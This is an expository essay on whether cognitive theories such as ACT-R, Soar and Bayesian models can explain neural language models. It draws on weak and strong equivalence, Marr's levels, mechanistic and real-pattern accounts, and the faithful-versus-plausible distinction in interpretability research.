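# Whether a cognitive theory can explain a neural generative model

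## Neural generative models, cognitive theories and the claim at issue

A neural generative model is a neural network trained to produce data such as text, images or sound. The best-known kind is the language model, which produces text one small piece at a time. A cognitive theory accounts for behaviour in terms of states and rules that a person can interpret, such as goals, beliefs, memories and procedures. Psychologists and AI researchers were building such theories, for human minds and for programs that imitate them, decades before the first capable language model. Some researchers now fit the same theories to language models to try to explain what the networks do. It is an open question when a theory that fits a network also explains it, and when it only redescribes the network's behaviour in familiar words.

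### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 201,088, according to a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026).

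The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a second step transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann write that the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. A program picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

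A neural generative model uses two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are set during training, when an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the token that comes next in some text and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Activations are computed for a particular input, so they differ from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. Mistral (2026) gives 1.05 trillion for its Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active at a time.

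Engineers can read any weight in a trained model and repeat any multiplication it performs. But, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, nobody can predict everything the model will do from its training objective, data and design, and with billions of weights it is hard to say what procedure produced a given answer. Cognitive theories are one candidate for explaining what these models do and how they do it.

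### Prompts, steering and held-out data

More training changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights. Two other methods change its behaviour without changing the weights, and researchers use both to test theories about networks.

In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain a few dozen English sentences, each with its French translation, and end with an untranslated English sentence. Brown and colleagues, who named the method, typically put 10 to 100 examples before the new case. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists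 several interpretations of in-context learning, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent (the usual training procedure), linear regression and learning to learn.

Steering acts directly on a model's activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe it as choosing a concept, computing a vector that represents it, and adding that vector to the activations at certain layers while the model generates text. One way to get the vector is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. An activation vector *v* then becomes *v* + *m*·*d*, where *d* is the direction of the concept and *m* is the strength of the steering. The method works for concepts as abstract as truthfulness or refusal. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual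 Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that it is unclear why the method works.

Fitting a theory to a network means adjusting the theory's parameters until its outputs come close to the network's. A theory with enough parameters can match the data it was fitted to and fail on everything else. The standard precaution is to fit the theory to some of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. Bigelow and colleagues did this with a short Bayesian formula for the yes-or-no answers of a Llama model under prompting and steering. They divided the steering strengths into ten groups and predicted each group with the formula fitted to the other nine. The predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five sets of questions. That is a very good fit, although the held-out data contained new steering strengths rather than new kinds of question, which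 would have been a harder test.

A related problem arises when researchers test the network itself. Language models train on so much of the internet that the test items may already be in the training text. Brown and colleagues found a few datasets where such overlap could have inflated GPT-3's scores. It could also have inflated GPT-4's human-level results on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. Keller and Eisenmann report that when other researchers wrote new items from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

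### Cognitive theories and cognitive architectures

A cognitive theory can be as small as one formula for how people revise a belief given new evidence. The largest are cognitive architectures, which specify the memories and processes that a mind has regardless of its task. Two of the most prominent are ACT-R and Soar. John Laird, who helped create Soar, compares them piece by piece in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022).

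Both have the same general layout. Working memory holds the current situation and goals. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, as if-then rules that test the contents of working memory and change them. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences that rules can retrieve. The system produces behaviour by repeatedly selecting one action and carrying it out, and in models of people each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Learning changes only the contents of the memories, not the layout.

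West, Eckler and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition*, show what a fact looks like in ACT-R: a small record with a name (Fido), a kind (dog) and a breed (labrador). To find out what the dog is called, a rule sends declarative memory the same record with the name left blank. If several rules match the situation at once, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility, a number that reflects how useful the rule has been. Each stored fact also carries a number for how recently and how often the system has used it. As Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, note, the time a retrieval takes depends on this number, so an ACT-R model can predict how long a person needs to remember something as well as what the person remembers. (ACT-R's users call the number "activation". It has no connection with the activations of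 a neural network.)

Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom wrote the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Its cycle has five phases, which *CogRec* (2025) lists as input, propose, select, apply and output. A common demonstration, also used in *NL2GenSym* (2025), is the puzzle of measuring out a certain amount of water with unmarked jugs. Rules propose possible moves, such as filling one jug or pouring it into the other. If the rules are enough to select one move, Soar makes it. Otherwise Soar has reached an impasse, so it treats the choice as a smaller problem and runs the same cycle on that. It then stores the answer as a new rule, so the same impasse need not come up again.

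Laird describes ACT-R as mainly a tool for modelling human behaviour and Soar as mainly a platform for general AI agents, though each has also been used to some extent for the other purpose. More important here is that after a model built in either one has acted, its builder can identify and read the rule that fired and the facts it used. A language model has no such readable rules or facts. It represents information as vectors, and nothing in its design or training explicitly requires it to form symbols.

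### Rosenbloom's comparison

*A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) compares the two approaches. Rosenbloom, who worked on Soar before building another architecture called Sigma, defines a theory as any body of material about some phenomena. Under this broad definition, a language model can itself be a theory of the mind, and he calls such theories generative. He uses "cognitive theories" for those based on symbols, like Soar and ACT-R, and their hybrid descendants.

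He divides every such theory into an architecture and its variable content, which together make a system. His example is Newton's law of gravitation, in which the equation is the architecture and the masses and distance are variable content. Even without values filled in, the equation implies that larger masses and shorter distances mean a stronger pull. In Soar, the memories and the decision cycle belong to the architecture, and the rules and facts for a particular task are variable content. In a language model, the architecture is the network's equations, and the variable content is the learned weights.

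Rosenbloom then rates both families on five criteria from his book *On Minds* (2026), once for the architectures alone and once for whole systems.

| Criterion | Meaning | Architectures alone | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Accuracy about the phenomena, and support for the theory's parts | Hard to judge for either family | Possible to judge for both; shared benchmarks suit generative systems better |
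| Lawfulness | Coherence, and statement in general principles | Generative ahead of most cognitive | Cognitive ahead |
| Usability | Completeness, feasible computation and clarity | Generative simpler and easier to compute; cognitive more complete | Cognitive clearer and easier to compute; generative more complete |
| Beauty | Clarity, and wide coverage from a small theory | Cognitive have the power, generative the clarity | The reverse |
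| Comprehensiveness | Coverage of a whole natural domain | Cognitive ahead | Generative ahead |

On several rows the advantage changes sides between the third column and the fourth, most clearly for lawfulness. Architectures of both families are coherent, since people designed them with care. But a few general equations describe the whole architecture of a language model, whereas most cognitive architectures exist as long verbal descriptions or large bodies of code. (There are exceptions, such as one group's formal specification of Soar.) When the variable content is included, cognitive systems have the advantage. Their content consists largely of symbolic rules and facts, often written by hand. Rosenbloom concedes that symbols do not guarantee lawfulness, but they are a better basis for it than masses of parameter values. A trained network's content has coherence and general principles only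 as a side effect of training, if it has them at all.

These are one expert's judgements, not backed by measurements, as the word "qualitative" in the title indicates. He spent his career on one of the two sides, though he rates that side lower on architectural lawfulness. He also suggests that the lawlessness of trained networks helps to cause their hallucinations (confident false statements), but he offers no test of this conjecture. Some of the completeness ratings are also out of date. He faults generative architectures for lacking deliberate, reflective thought, while allowing that prompting a model to reason step by step supplies a limited form of it. Since then, developers have trained models specifically to write out reasoning before they answer. Such progress is less likely to change the lawfulness rating, because a model that reasons at length is still a mass of learned weights.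 Findings of symbol-like representations inside trained networks, like those that Keller and Eisenmann survey, are more relevant to that rating. They suggest that training sometimes produces some order, which his phrase "side effect" allows for, but they cover only small parts of what a model does.

At the end of his discussion of lawful systems, Rosenbloom considers whether explaining the trained network could make up for what it lacks. He grants that attempts to explain generative systems may reduce their lawlessness, but says that even a successful attempt "at best provides a cognitive theory of the generative theory". He does not develop the point beyond this sentence, give a worked example, or say what would make an explanation successful. The closest he comes to it again is a passing comment that even explainable generative systems would fall short of beauty. Still, he is making a substantial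 claim, that the explanation would be a second theory, of a different kind, whose subject is the first.

### Two directions of explanation

Two kinds of research connect psychology and language models, and they are easy to confuse. The first uses a neural network as a theory of people. West and colleagues, for example, describe large generative networks as candidate models of how humans perceive, imagine and use language, areas where traditional cognitive modelling lacks detailed accounts. Another example is Centaur, a language model further trained on the results of 160 psychological experiments. The second kind uses a cognitive theory to explain a network. For example, the Bayesian formula of Bigelow and colleagues describes how a language model's answers shift, using concepts of belief and evidence from the study of human thinking.

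Papers that use a language model to predict human behavior are easy to confuse with papers that use a cognitive theory to explain a language model, because both may contain a psychological test, a language model and a high correlation. They differ in what evidence would show them wrong. If Centaur chooses differently from human subjects, its predictions are wrong, because it is supposed to predict human choices. But a Bayesian formula may still describe a network correctly even if people don't revise their beliefs as the formula requires. And even if a network gave human answers to every question in a psychology textbook, that would not show how it arrives at them.

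Engineers also combine the two technologies without trying to explain either one. In the recommender system of *CogRec*, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse and stores the answer as a rule. Fan and Lan review dozens of recent agents built around language models and compare their parts with those of older cognitive architectures. Such systems show that the parts can work together, but they are no evidence that the language model resembles Soar.

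Rosenbloom's remark concerns the second direction, using a theory of the mind to explain the network. Familiar vocabulary is especially likely to mislead there. Fan and Lan found the same problem with agents, where "memory" can mean a log of events, a searchable store or the text currently in the prompt. They accept a correspondence between an old mechanism and a new one only if the states match, the transitions between states match, and the new mechanism keeps at least one property of the original. A shared name, a similar diagram or a comparable output is not enough on its own.

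## What a theory must do to explain a trained network

Fan and Lan's condition, that states and transitions must match, is one of several standards for explaining how a system behaves. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have defended looser and stricter ones, so the same theory can count as an explanation under one standard and only as a description under another.

### Same outputs or same steps

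Suppose a machine takes a positive whole number *n* and returns the sum of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Given 100, it returns 5050. One theory is that the machine runs a loop, starting at zero and adding 1, then 2, and so on up to 100. Another is that it uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Both methods give the right answer for every positive whole number, so we can't tell which one the machine uses by checking its answers.

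The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same steps. The loop and the formula are only weakly equivalent, and counting operations or breaking a part reveals the difference.

| | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for *n* = 100 | 5050 | 5050 |
| Operations for *n* = 100 | 100 additions to the total | One addition, one multiplication, one division |
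| Operations for *n* = 1000 | 1000 additions to the total | The same three |
| Example of damage | Skips the number 37 | Loses the final halving |
| Damaged sum for *n* = 10 | 55 (correct) | 110 |
| Damaged sum for *n* = 100 | 5013 | 10,100 |
| Undamaged output for *n* = −5 | 0 (nothing to add) | 10 |

The last row is a reminder that even weak equivalence holds only over some range of inputs.

Psychologists look for similar clues in people. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* considers evidence from processing times, the relative complexity of tasks and people's own reports, and concludes that research on the mind's procedures must be done together with research on the brain. Timing is less useful for studying a language model, which passes every token through the same number of layers whether the problem is easy or hard. Researchers can still get evidence by damaging parts of the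 model or giving it unusual inputs.

To compare steps, one also has to decide what counts as a step. If the summing machine can only add, it must multiply 100 by 101 by repeated addition, and the formula takes far more than three operations. Pylyshyn therefore separated a mind's fixed basic capacities, its "functional architecture", from the procedures that run on them. By his test, a capacity is basic only if a person's goals and beliefs cannot influence it. We know a language model's basic operations because engineers wrote them. They include multiplying vectors by weights, attention and softmax. Recalling a fact and weighing a goal are not among them, so a theory that treats either as a single step must still explain how the network performs it.

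### Prediction

The loosest standard requires only that a theory predict well. In *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, Thompson finds versions of this view, known as predictivism, among computational neuroscientists. Ilya Nemenman, for instance, judges a model by whether it generalises to new data and experiments with as few parameters as possible. Thompson reads him as having little interest in whether the model is also true.

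A theory can predict something without explaining it. A standard example in philosophy is a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Thompson's other example is closer to fitting theories to networks. Johann Balmer used trial and error to find a formula for the four visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. The formula also predicted lines outside the visible range that nobody had yet observed. But nothing in it had a physical interpretation, and it did not explain why hydrogen should produce those lines rather than others.

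Balmer's formula predicted data it had not been fitted to, as Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian formula did for held-out steering strengths. Balmer's success was if anything more impressive, because his formula held in a new region of the spectrum, but neither success shows why the formula works.

### Marr's levels and rational analysis

The vision neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a complete explanation of an information-processing system covers three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For the summing machine, the computational level is the sum and its purpose, the algorithmic level is the loop or the formula, and the implementation level is the circuits. Weakly equivalent machines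 share a function at the computational level, and strongly equivalent ones also share an algorithm.

Marr gave the computational level priority. He gave the example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order of the items, and addition has that property, so the rules of arithmetic explain why the register adds. *Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) recounts his scathing criticism of psychological theories that started from mechanisms instead. He was criticizing the rule-based models of Herbert Simon and Soar's co-author Allen Newell, and worried that such work could end in programs that "mimic in an unenlightening way".

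*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three levels to language models. At the computational level, researchers who study these models have an advantage over psychologists because people wrote the training objective, next-token prediction, whereas psychologists can only guess what evolution shaped the mind to do. McCoy and colleagues (2024) predicted from that objective that a model should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. On a simple cipher, it scored 51% when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

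This is a good result because the prediction followed from the training objective rather than from a curve fitted to GPT-4's errors. It explains why errors fall where they do, but not how the network counts. Developers now also train models on objectives other than prediction, such as getting a checkable answer right, so an argument from next-token prediction alone explains less of a current model's behaviour than it did of GPT-4's.

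John Anderson, the psychologist who created ACT-R, developed rational analysis around 1990 as a method for explaining a system at the computational level. The theorist specifies a task, the data available and the limits on computation, works out the best possible response, and compares it with what the system does. Many rational analyses use Bayes' rule to derive the best response, but they can be useful even if the system doesn't do Bayesian calculations. Ku and colleagues point out that the system's departures from the best response are also informative, because they show where an explanation at another level is needed.

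Probability judgements provide an example. For any two events A and B, the quantity P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the four probabilities separately, the quantity deviated systematically from zero, in a pattern resembling people's. Ku and colleagues describe another experiment, in which language models chose between gambles. Their choices were almost completely rational if they reasoned step by step first. Otherwise their choices were noisy, and they sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. A theory that treats the models as rational choosers would fit very well when they reason first and badly when they don't.

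Cooper and Peebles doubt that the computational level can explain much by itself. A defender of an ideal theory can blame any failed prediction on a practical limit such as poor memory, which makes the theory hard to refute. They describe a study in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients by asking about symptoms. Cooper and two co-workers built three kinds of model of the task: Bayesian, associative and hypothesis-testing. With extra assumptions, each reproduced the main features of people's behaviour. The Bayesian model needed particular starting probabilities and a bias towards confirming evidence. The associative model needed strongly negative starting associations and some noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a memory that faded. People's behaviour alone was therefore not enough to choose between three quite different accounts of how they do the task.

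### Functional analysis and mechanisms

The philosopher Robert Cummins's account of explanation does address how a system works. A functional analysis explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities and showing how they combine. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes the product as a flow diagram in which one function manipulates information and passes the result to the next. The basic pieces are the architecture's built-in operations. A diagram of the loop would contain a counter, an adder and a check for the last number, while a diagram of the formula would contain a step that adds one, a multiplier and a halver. Either diagram shows how a machine could sum numbers, but we would still have to find out which one describes a particular machine.

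Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. The model may still leave out much of the mechanism. In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, Kaplan (2011) extends this condition to computational models, which he regards as a kind of mechanistic model.

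This condition can be tested on the summing machine. If the loop theory is true, some part of the machine holds a running total that goes 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. An engineer who changes the 10 to 20 during the run should get 5060 instead of 5050. A machine that uses the formula has no running total to change. Researchers can run the same sort of test on a neural network by altering its activations.

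Several philosophers reject Kaplan and Craver's condition as too narrow. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015) analyses a mathematical model and argues that it explains without fitting the mechanist framework. Such "minimal models" explain why systems made of different parts behave alike, by showing which details make no difference. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) likewise defends computational explanation as a distinct kind. Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, objects that mechanists often treat the flow diagrams of cognitive psychology as rough sketches of brain mechanisms, with details to follow. Neurobiologists did fill in the workings of the sodium channels in nerve cells, but the psychologists who improved on early models of attention as a filter produced better flow diagrams without ever filling in the mechanisms.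 If Stinson is right, many cognitive theories would fail the condition for human beings, before anyone applied them to a network.

Some of this dispute disappears once it is clear what the theory should explain. A minimal model could explain why many separately trained language models make the same error, but it would help less in explaining how one of them arrived at a particular answer. Thompson notes that training the same network repeatedly yields different solutions of similar quality, and therefore wants a general theory of intelligence not to depend on the exact function that any one network has learned. That is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but explaining what a particular network is doing requires knowledge of that network.

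Access to a system's parts does not guarantee an explanation of how it works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods of neuroscience to electrical measurements of a microprocessor. Thompson reports that they obtained reliable, repeatable descriptions of its activity, but none of these revealed the known account of how the chip works. A researcher who has recorded every activation of a language model could likewise describe its activity reliably without explaining how it works.

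### The dispute over vision

Neuroscientists have already had to apply these standards to neural networks, but with the network as the theory and the brain as its subject. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of neurons in the ventral visual system, the chain of brain areas involved in recognising things. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to predict how neurons would respond to new images, and its predictions were much better than those of traditional models. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues accept this predictive success and ask what the remaining disagreement is about.

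One camp holds that the networks explain vision, because at least some of their structure accurately represents the brain's in simplified form. The other holds that they only predict. Some in the second camp add that a network is so hard to understand that researchers are using one thing they don't understand to explain another. Colaço and colleagues consider the question of whether the networks explain vision badly posed, because a model can explain one thing about vision and not another, and can do so partially.

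Their most useful advice for a theorist is to declare which features of the model are supposed to be true of the system. Many people think that a network's successive layers correspond to successive areas of the visual system, though nobody thinks that the network has as many units as the visual system has neurons. The claim about layers could turn out to be false. Sexton and Love (2022) fed activity recorded from brain areas into a network to see whether it could still categorise images. Activity from even the early areas worked only when they put it into a late layer. This counts against matching early areas with early layers, but it doesn't make the network's predictions of neural activity any less accurate.

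Someone who proposes a cognitive theory of a language model must also say which of its terms, if any, correspond to something inside the model. They might offer a Bayesian formula as a description of the model's answers only, or they might also claim that some activations represent a prior probability and others the weight of the evidence. The second claim is much stronger, and a good fit to the answers is evidence mainly for the first. The cognitive theorist has one advantage over the vision scientists, because a theory of goals or beliefs is easy to understand from the start. The difficulty is entirely in mapping the theory onto the network.

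### The intentional stance and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that beliefs and goals need to correspond to separate parts of a system. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a test for whether those beliefs are real or just a convenient fiction.

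Dennett counts a pattern as real if it could be used to describe the data in fewer bits than listing the data in full, whether or not anybody has noticed it. His example is six pictures of 900 dots each. A program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message would give the rule and list the exceptions. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that this message would be no shorter than 900 bits.

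Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together at each tick. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could exist on this grid, and one estimate puts a version that also copies itself at 10¹³ cells. Dennett imagines such a computer playing chess. Someone who knows the rule could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knows chess could predict it with almost no work by looking for the best move, and would usually be right. Dennett argues that the chess player's goals and reasons are real patterns because they make prediction so much easier, even though the prediction sometimes fails.

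He goes further than the predictivists by arguing that a pattern of this kind has causal power that experiments can detect. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the size of the crowd more than changing its typeface does. The barometer's needle has no such power over the weather, because pushing it down does not cause a storm.

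Dennett also explains how behaviour can follow a rule that is written nowhere in the system. Selection favoured birds' wings that conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though the wings contain no statement of those principles. Training could likewise favour weights whose combined effect fits a simple rule, even if no activation represents the rule. A mechanist would then consider a theory that posits such an activation false. Dennett could still call the rule a real pattern.

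Dennett's view means he must accept that two theories may both be right. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman, Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, but each is sometimes wrong where the other is right, and neither can improve by studying the errors. Dennett thinks that in some such cases no deeper fact settles which beliefs she really has. He accepts that tracking the details of her brain would allow better predictions, but this would take far too much work to be practical.

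The standards part company over a single case, the claim that GPT-4 miscounts because its training favours probable text.

| Standard | Does the claim explain the miscounting? |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes, so long as errors on new tasks also follow frequency, as they did with the cipher |
| Computational level, rational analysis | Yes, as an answer to why the errors fall where they do |
| Functional analysis | No, because it does not divide counting into simpler operations |
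| Mechanistic mapping | No, because it names no activations that favour common numbers |
| Real patterns | Yes, if the rule and its exceptions make a shorter description than a list of all the answers |

### Rosenbloom's remark as an argument

Read strictly, Rosenbloom's remark about "a cognitive theory of the generative theory" means that such a theory would not really explain the network. The argument below would support that reading, but it is a reconstruction, and none of its premises comes from Rosenbloom's paper.

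1. An explanation of a trained network uses terms such as goals or rules.
2. Nobody built the network out of goals or rules.
3. A theory does not explain how a system works if its terms are not what the system was built from.

It would follow that the explanation does not tell anyone how the network works, however well it predicts.

The first premise is true of cognitive theories by definition, though some explanations of networks do not use such terms. The second is secure only if "built" refers to what the engineers did. They certainly put no rules into the network, but training may have produced something that functions as a rule. This is an empirical question, and the symbol-like representations in some networks suggest that training occasionally does this.

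The third premise has well-known counterexamples. A gas is made of molecules, not of temperature and pressure, and no single molecule has a temperature. Yet thermodynamics explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire. At a fixed volume, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles the pressure. Compiled programs are another counterexample. A programmer writes a loop with a variable called "total", and a compiler translates it into instructions for a chip that has only registers and memory addresses. "It adds each number to the total" can still be a good explanation of why the program prints 5050.

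A mechanist such as Kaplan or Craver can reply that both examples work because of a mapping. Temperature in a gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and "total" corresponds to a register whose contents change as the source code requires. Without such links, the gas law would be in the same position as Balmer's formula. Compiler optimization strengthens this reply. Clang, a widely used C compiler, can replace this loop, which sums consecutive numbers, with arithmetic equivalent to the formula. The program still prints 5050, but the programmer's explanation is now false because nothing in the running code adds up the numbers one by one.

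The third premise therefore needs to be amended. A theory may use terms that played no part in building a system, and it explains how the system works if those terms correspond to states and processes that produce the behaviour. Dennett would object that even this is too strict, since he requires no such correspondence. "It adds the numbers from 1 to *n*" is still a compact way to predict the program's output after Clang has removed the loop, so the missing loop is a problem for him only if the question is about the steps the program carries out.

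The amended argument shows what evidence a cognitive theory of a network needs, but no longer shows that such a theory must fall short. Compiler writers can usually supply that evidence, because they designed the translation from source code to machine code and can trace it. Training leaves no comparable record of how a network's weights relate to goals or rules, so researchers have to look for a correspondence by experiment and may not find one.

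Rosenbloom's remark still holds on a milder reading, which is that even a successful explanation would not make the weights themselves any more lawful. Similarly, the simple gas law does not make the motion of the molecules any more orderly, and physicists do not usually consider that a flaw in thermodynamics.

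## Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation of a network can convince people even if nothing in the network corresponds to it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They took both terms from earlier work, but complained that researchers often conflated the two or did not say which one they were measuring.

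An explanation can easily be faithful or plausible without being both. Engineers can attach a text generator to a classifier and train it on reasons that people have written for similar decisions. The generator learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to how the classifier decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with the program's explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind if the judge believes it describes how the program made the forecast.

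### Why approval is a poor test

Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing whether an explanation is faithful by asking people to rate it, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also reject comparing an explanation with the reasons a person would give for the correct answer. Models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may not resemble anything a sensible person would think.

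An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words, supposedly to show what a model relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

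Cognitive theories are especially likely to be plausible without being faithful. People routinely explain each other by goals and beliefs, so an explanation in those terms sounds right before anyone has tested it. Human judgement still has a role in interpreting the results of experiments, such as changing the running total in a summing machine.

### Three assumptions behind the usual tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without defending.

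The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers rely on it when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, and they score how often it agrees with the network. If the explanation and the network used the same process, they would give the same outputs, so a disagreement counts against the explanation. But matching outputs do not imply matching processes. The two summing machines agree on every positive whole number, although one uses a loop and the other a formula. Under the assumption, a method that correctly reported this difference would be unfaithful, because it would give different explanations of models with identical outputs.

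According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. A researcher can therefore alter an input slightly and suspect the explanation is unfaithful if it changes while the decision stays the same. This test often makes sense, but a program could use the loop for numbers up to 999 and the formula from 1000 upwards, and a faithful explanation of that program would have to change between 999 and 1000.

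The linearity assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Explanations that highlight important words rely on this assumption. To test such an explanation, researchers delete the highlighted words to see whether the decision changes, or delete the others to see whether it stays the same. The assumption often fails in ordinary language. In a review that calls a film "not bad", for example, the effect of each word depends on the other.

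### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to refute explanation methods with individual counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because they expected every method to fail. They argued that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it must depart from the model's real process on some inputs.

That argument overgeneralizes. Leaving something out of an explanation causes errors only if it affects what the explanation is meant to cover. "It adds each number to the total" leaves out the machine's voltages but is still true of the loop on every run. For trained networks, it is reasonable to expect a simple description to have errors, since nobody designed the networks to follow one without exceptions.

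They propose asking instead whether and where an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. An explanation method might be faithful when a model judges film reviews but not when it answers questions. It might also be faithful only for a group of similar inputs, or for a single input.

### Explanatory faithfulness

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply a stricter standard to research that explains networks by their internal workings. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of data, to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations there. The distinction is close to Pylyshyn's between weak and strong equivalence, except that explanatory faithfulness comes in degrees.

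An explanation that matches a network perfectly is easy to produce but nearly useless. Anyone can print every multiplication the network performs on an input, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the printout amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. They want an explanation short enough to understand, which has to leave out detail. How much it can leave out depends on its purpose, since guaranteeing that a system is safe takes more precision than steering it roughly. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision.

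Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to judge whether an explanation has found the real process. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a near miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong. Balmer's formula accurately predicted spectral lines, but these are equivalent only to a network's outputs, and getting every layer right by luck would be much harder. Their example of success is the account by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Other explanations predict the activations at each layer less accurately, and substituting them for part of the network noticeably changes its performance.

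Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability. The cube, pen and rod examples in this table are theirs.

| Condition | Requirement | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explains the network, not the larger program around it | "95" is probable because some activations favour numbers ending in 5 | The chatbot got the sum right because it used a calculator |
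| Ontic | Refers to things that really exist | The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
| Causal-mechanistic | Gives the causes step by step, without gaps | The rod grew because heat made its atoms vibrate more and move apart | The rod grew because all metals expand when heated |
| Falsifiable | Rules out some possible results | The machine keeps a running total, so changing 10 to 20 will add 10 to the answer | The machine uses whatever method suits the number |

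An explanation can meet one condition and fail another. The tungsten explanation refers to real things but gives no steps. The aether explanation does give steps, but they involve something that does not exist.

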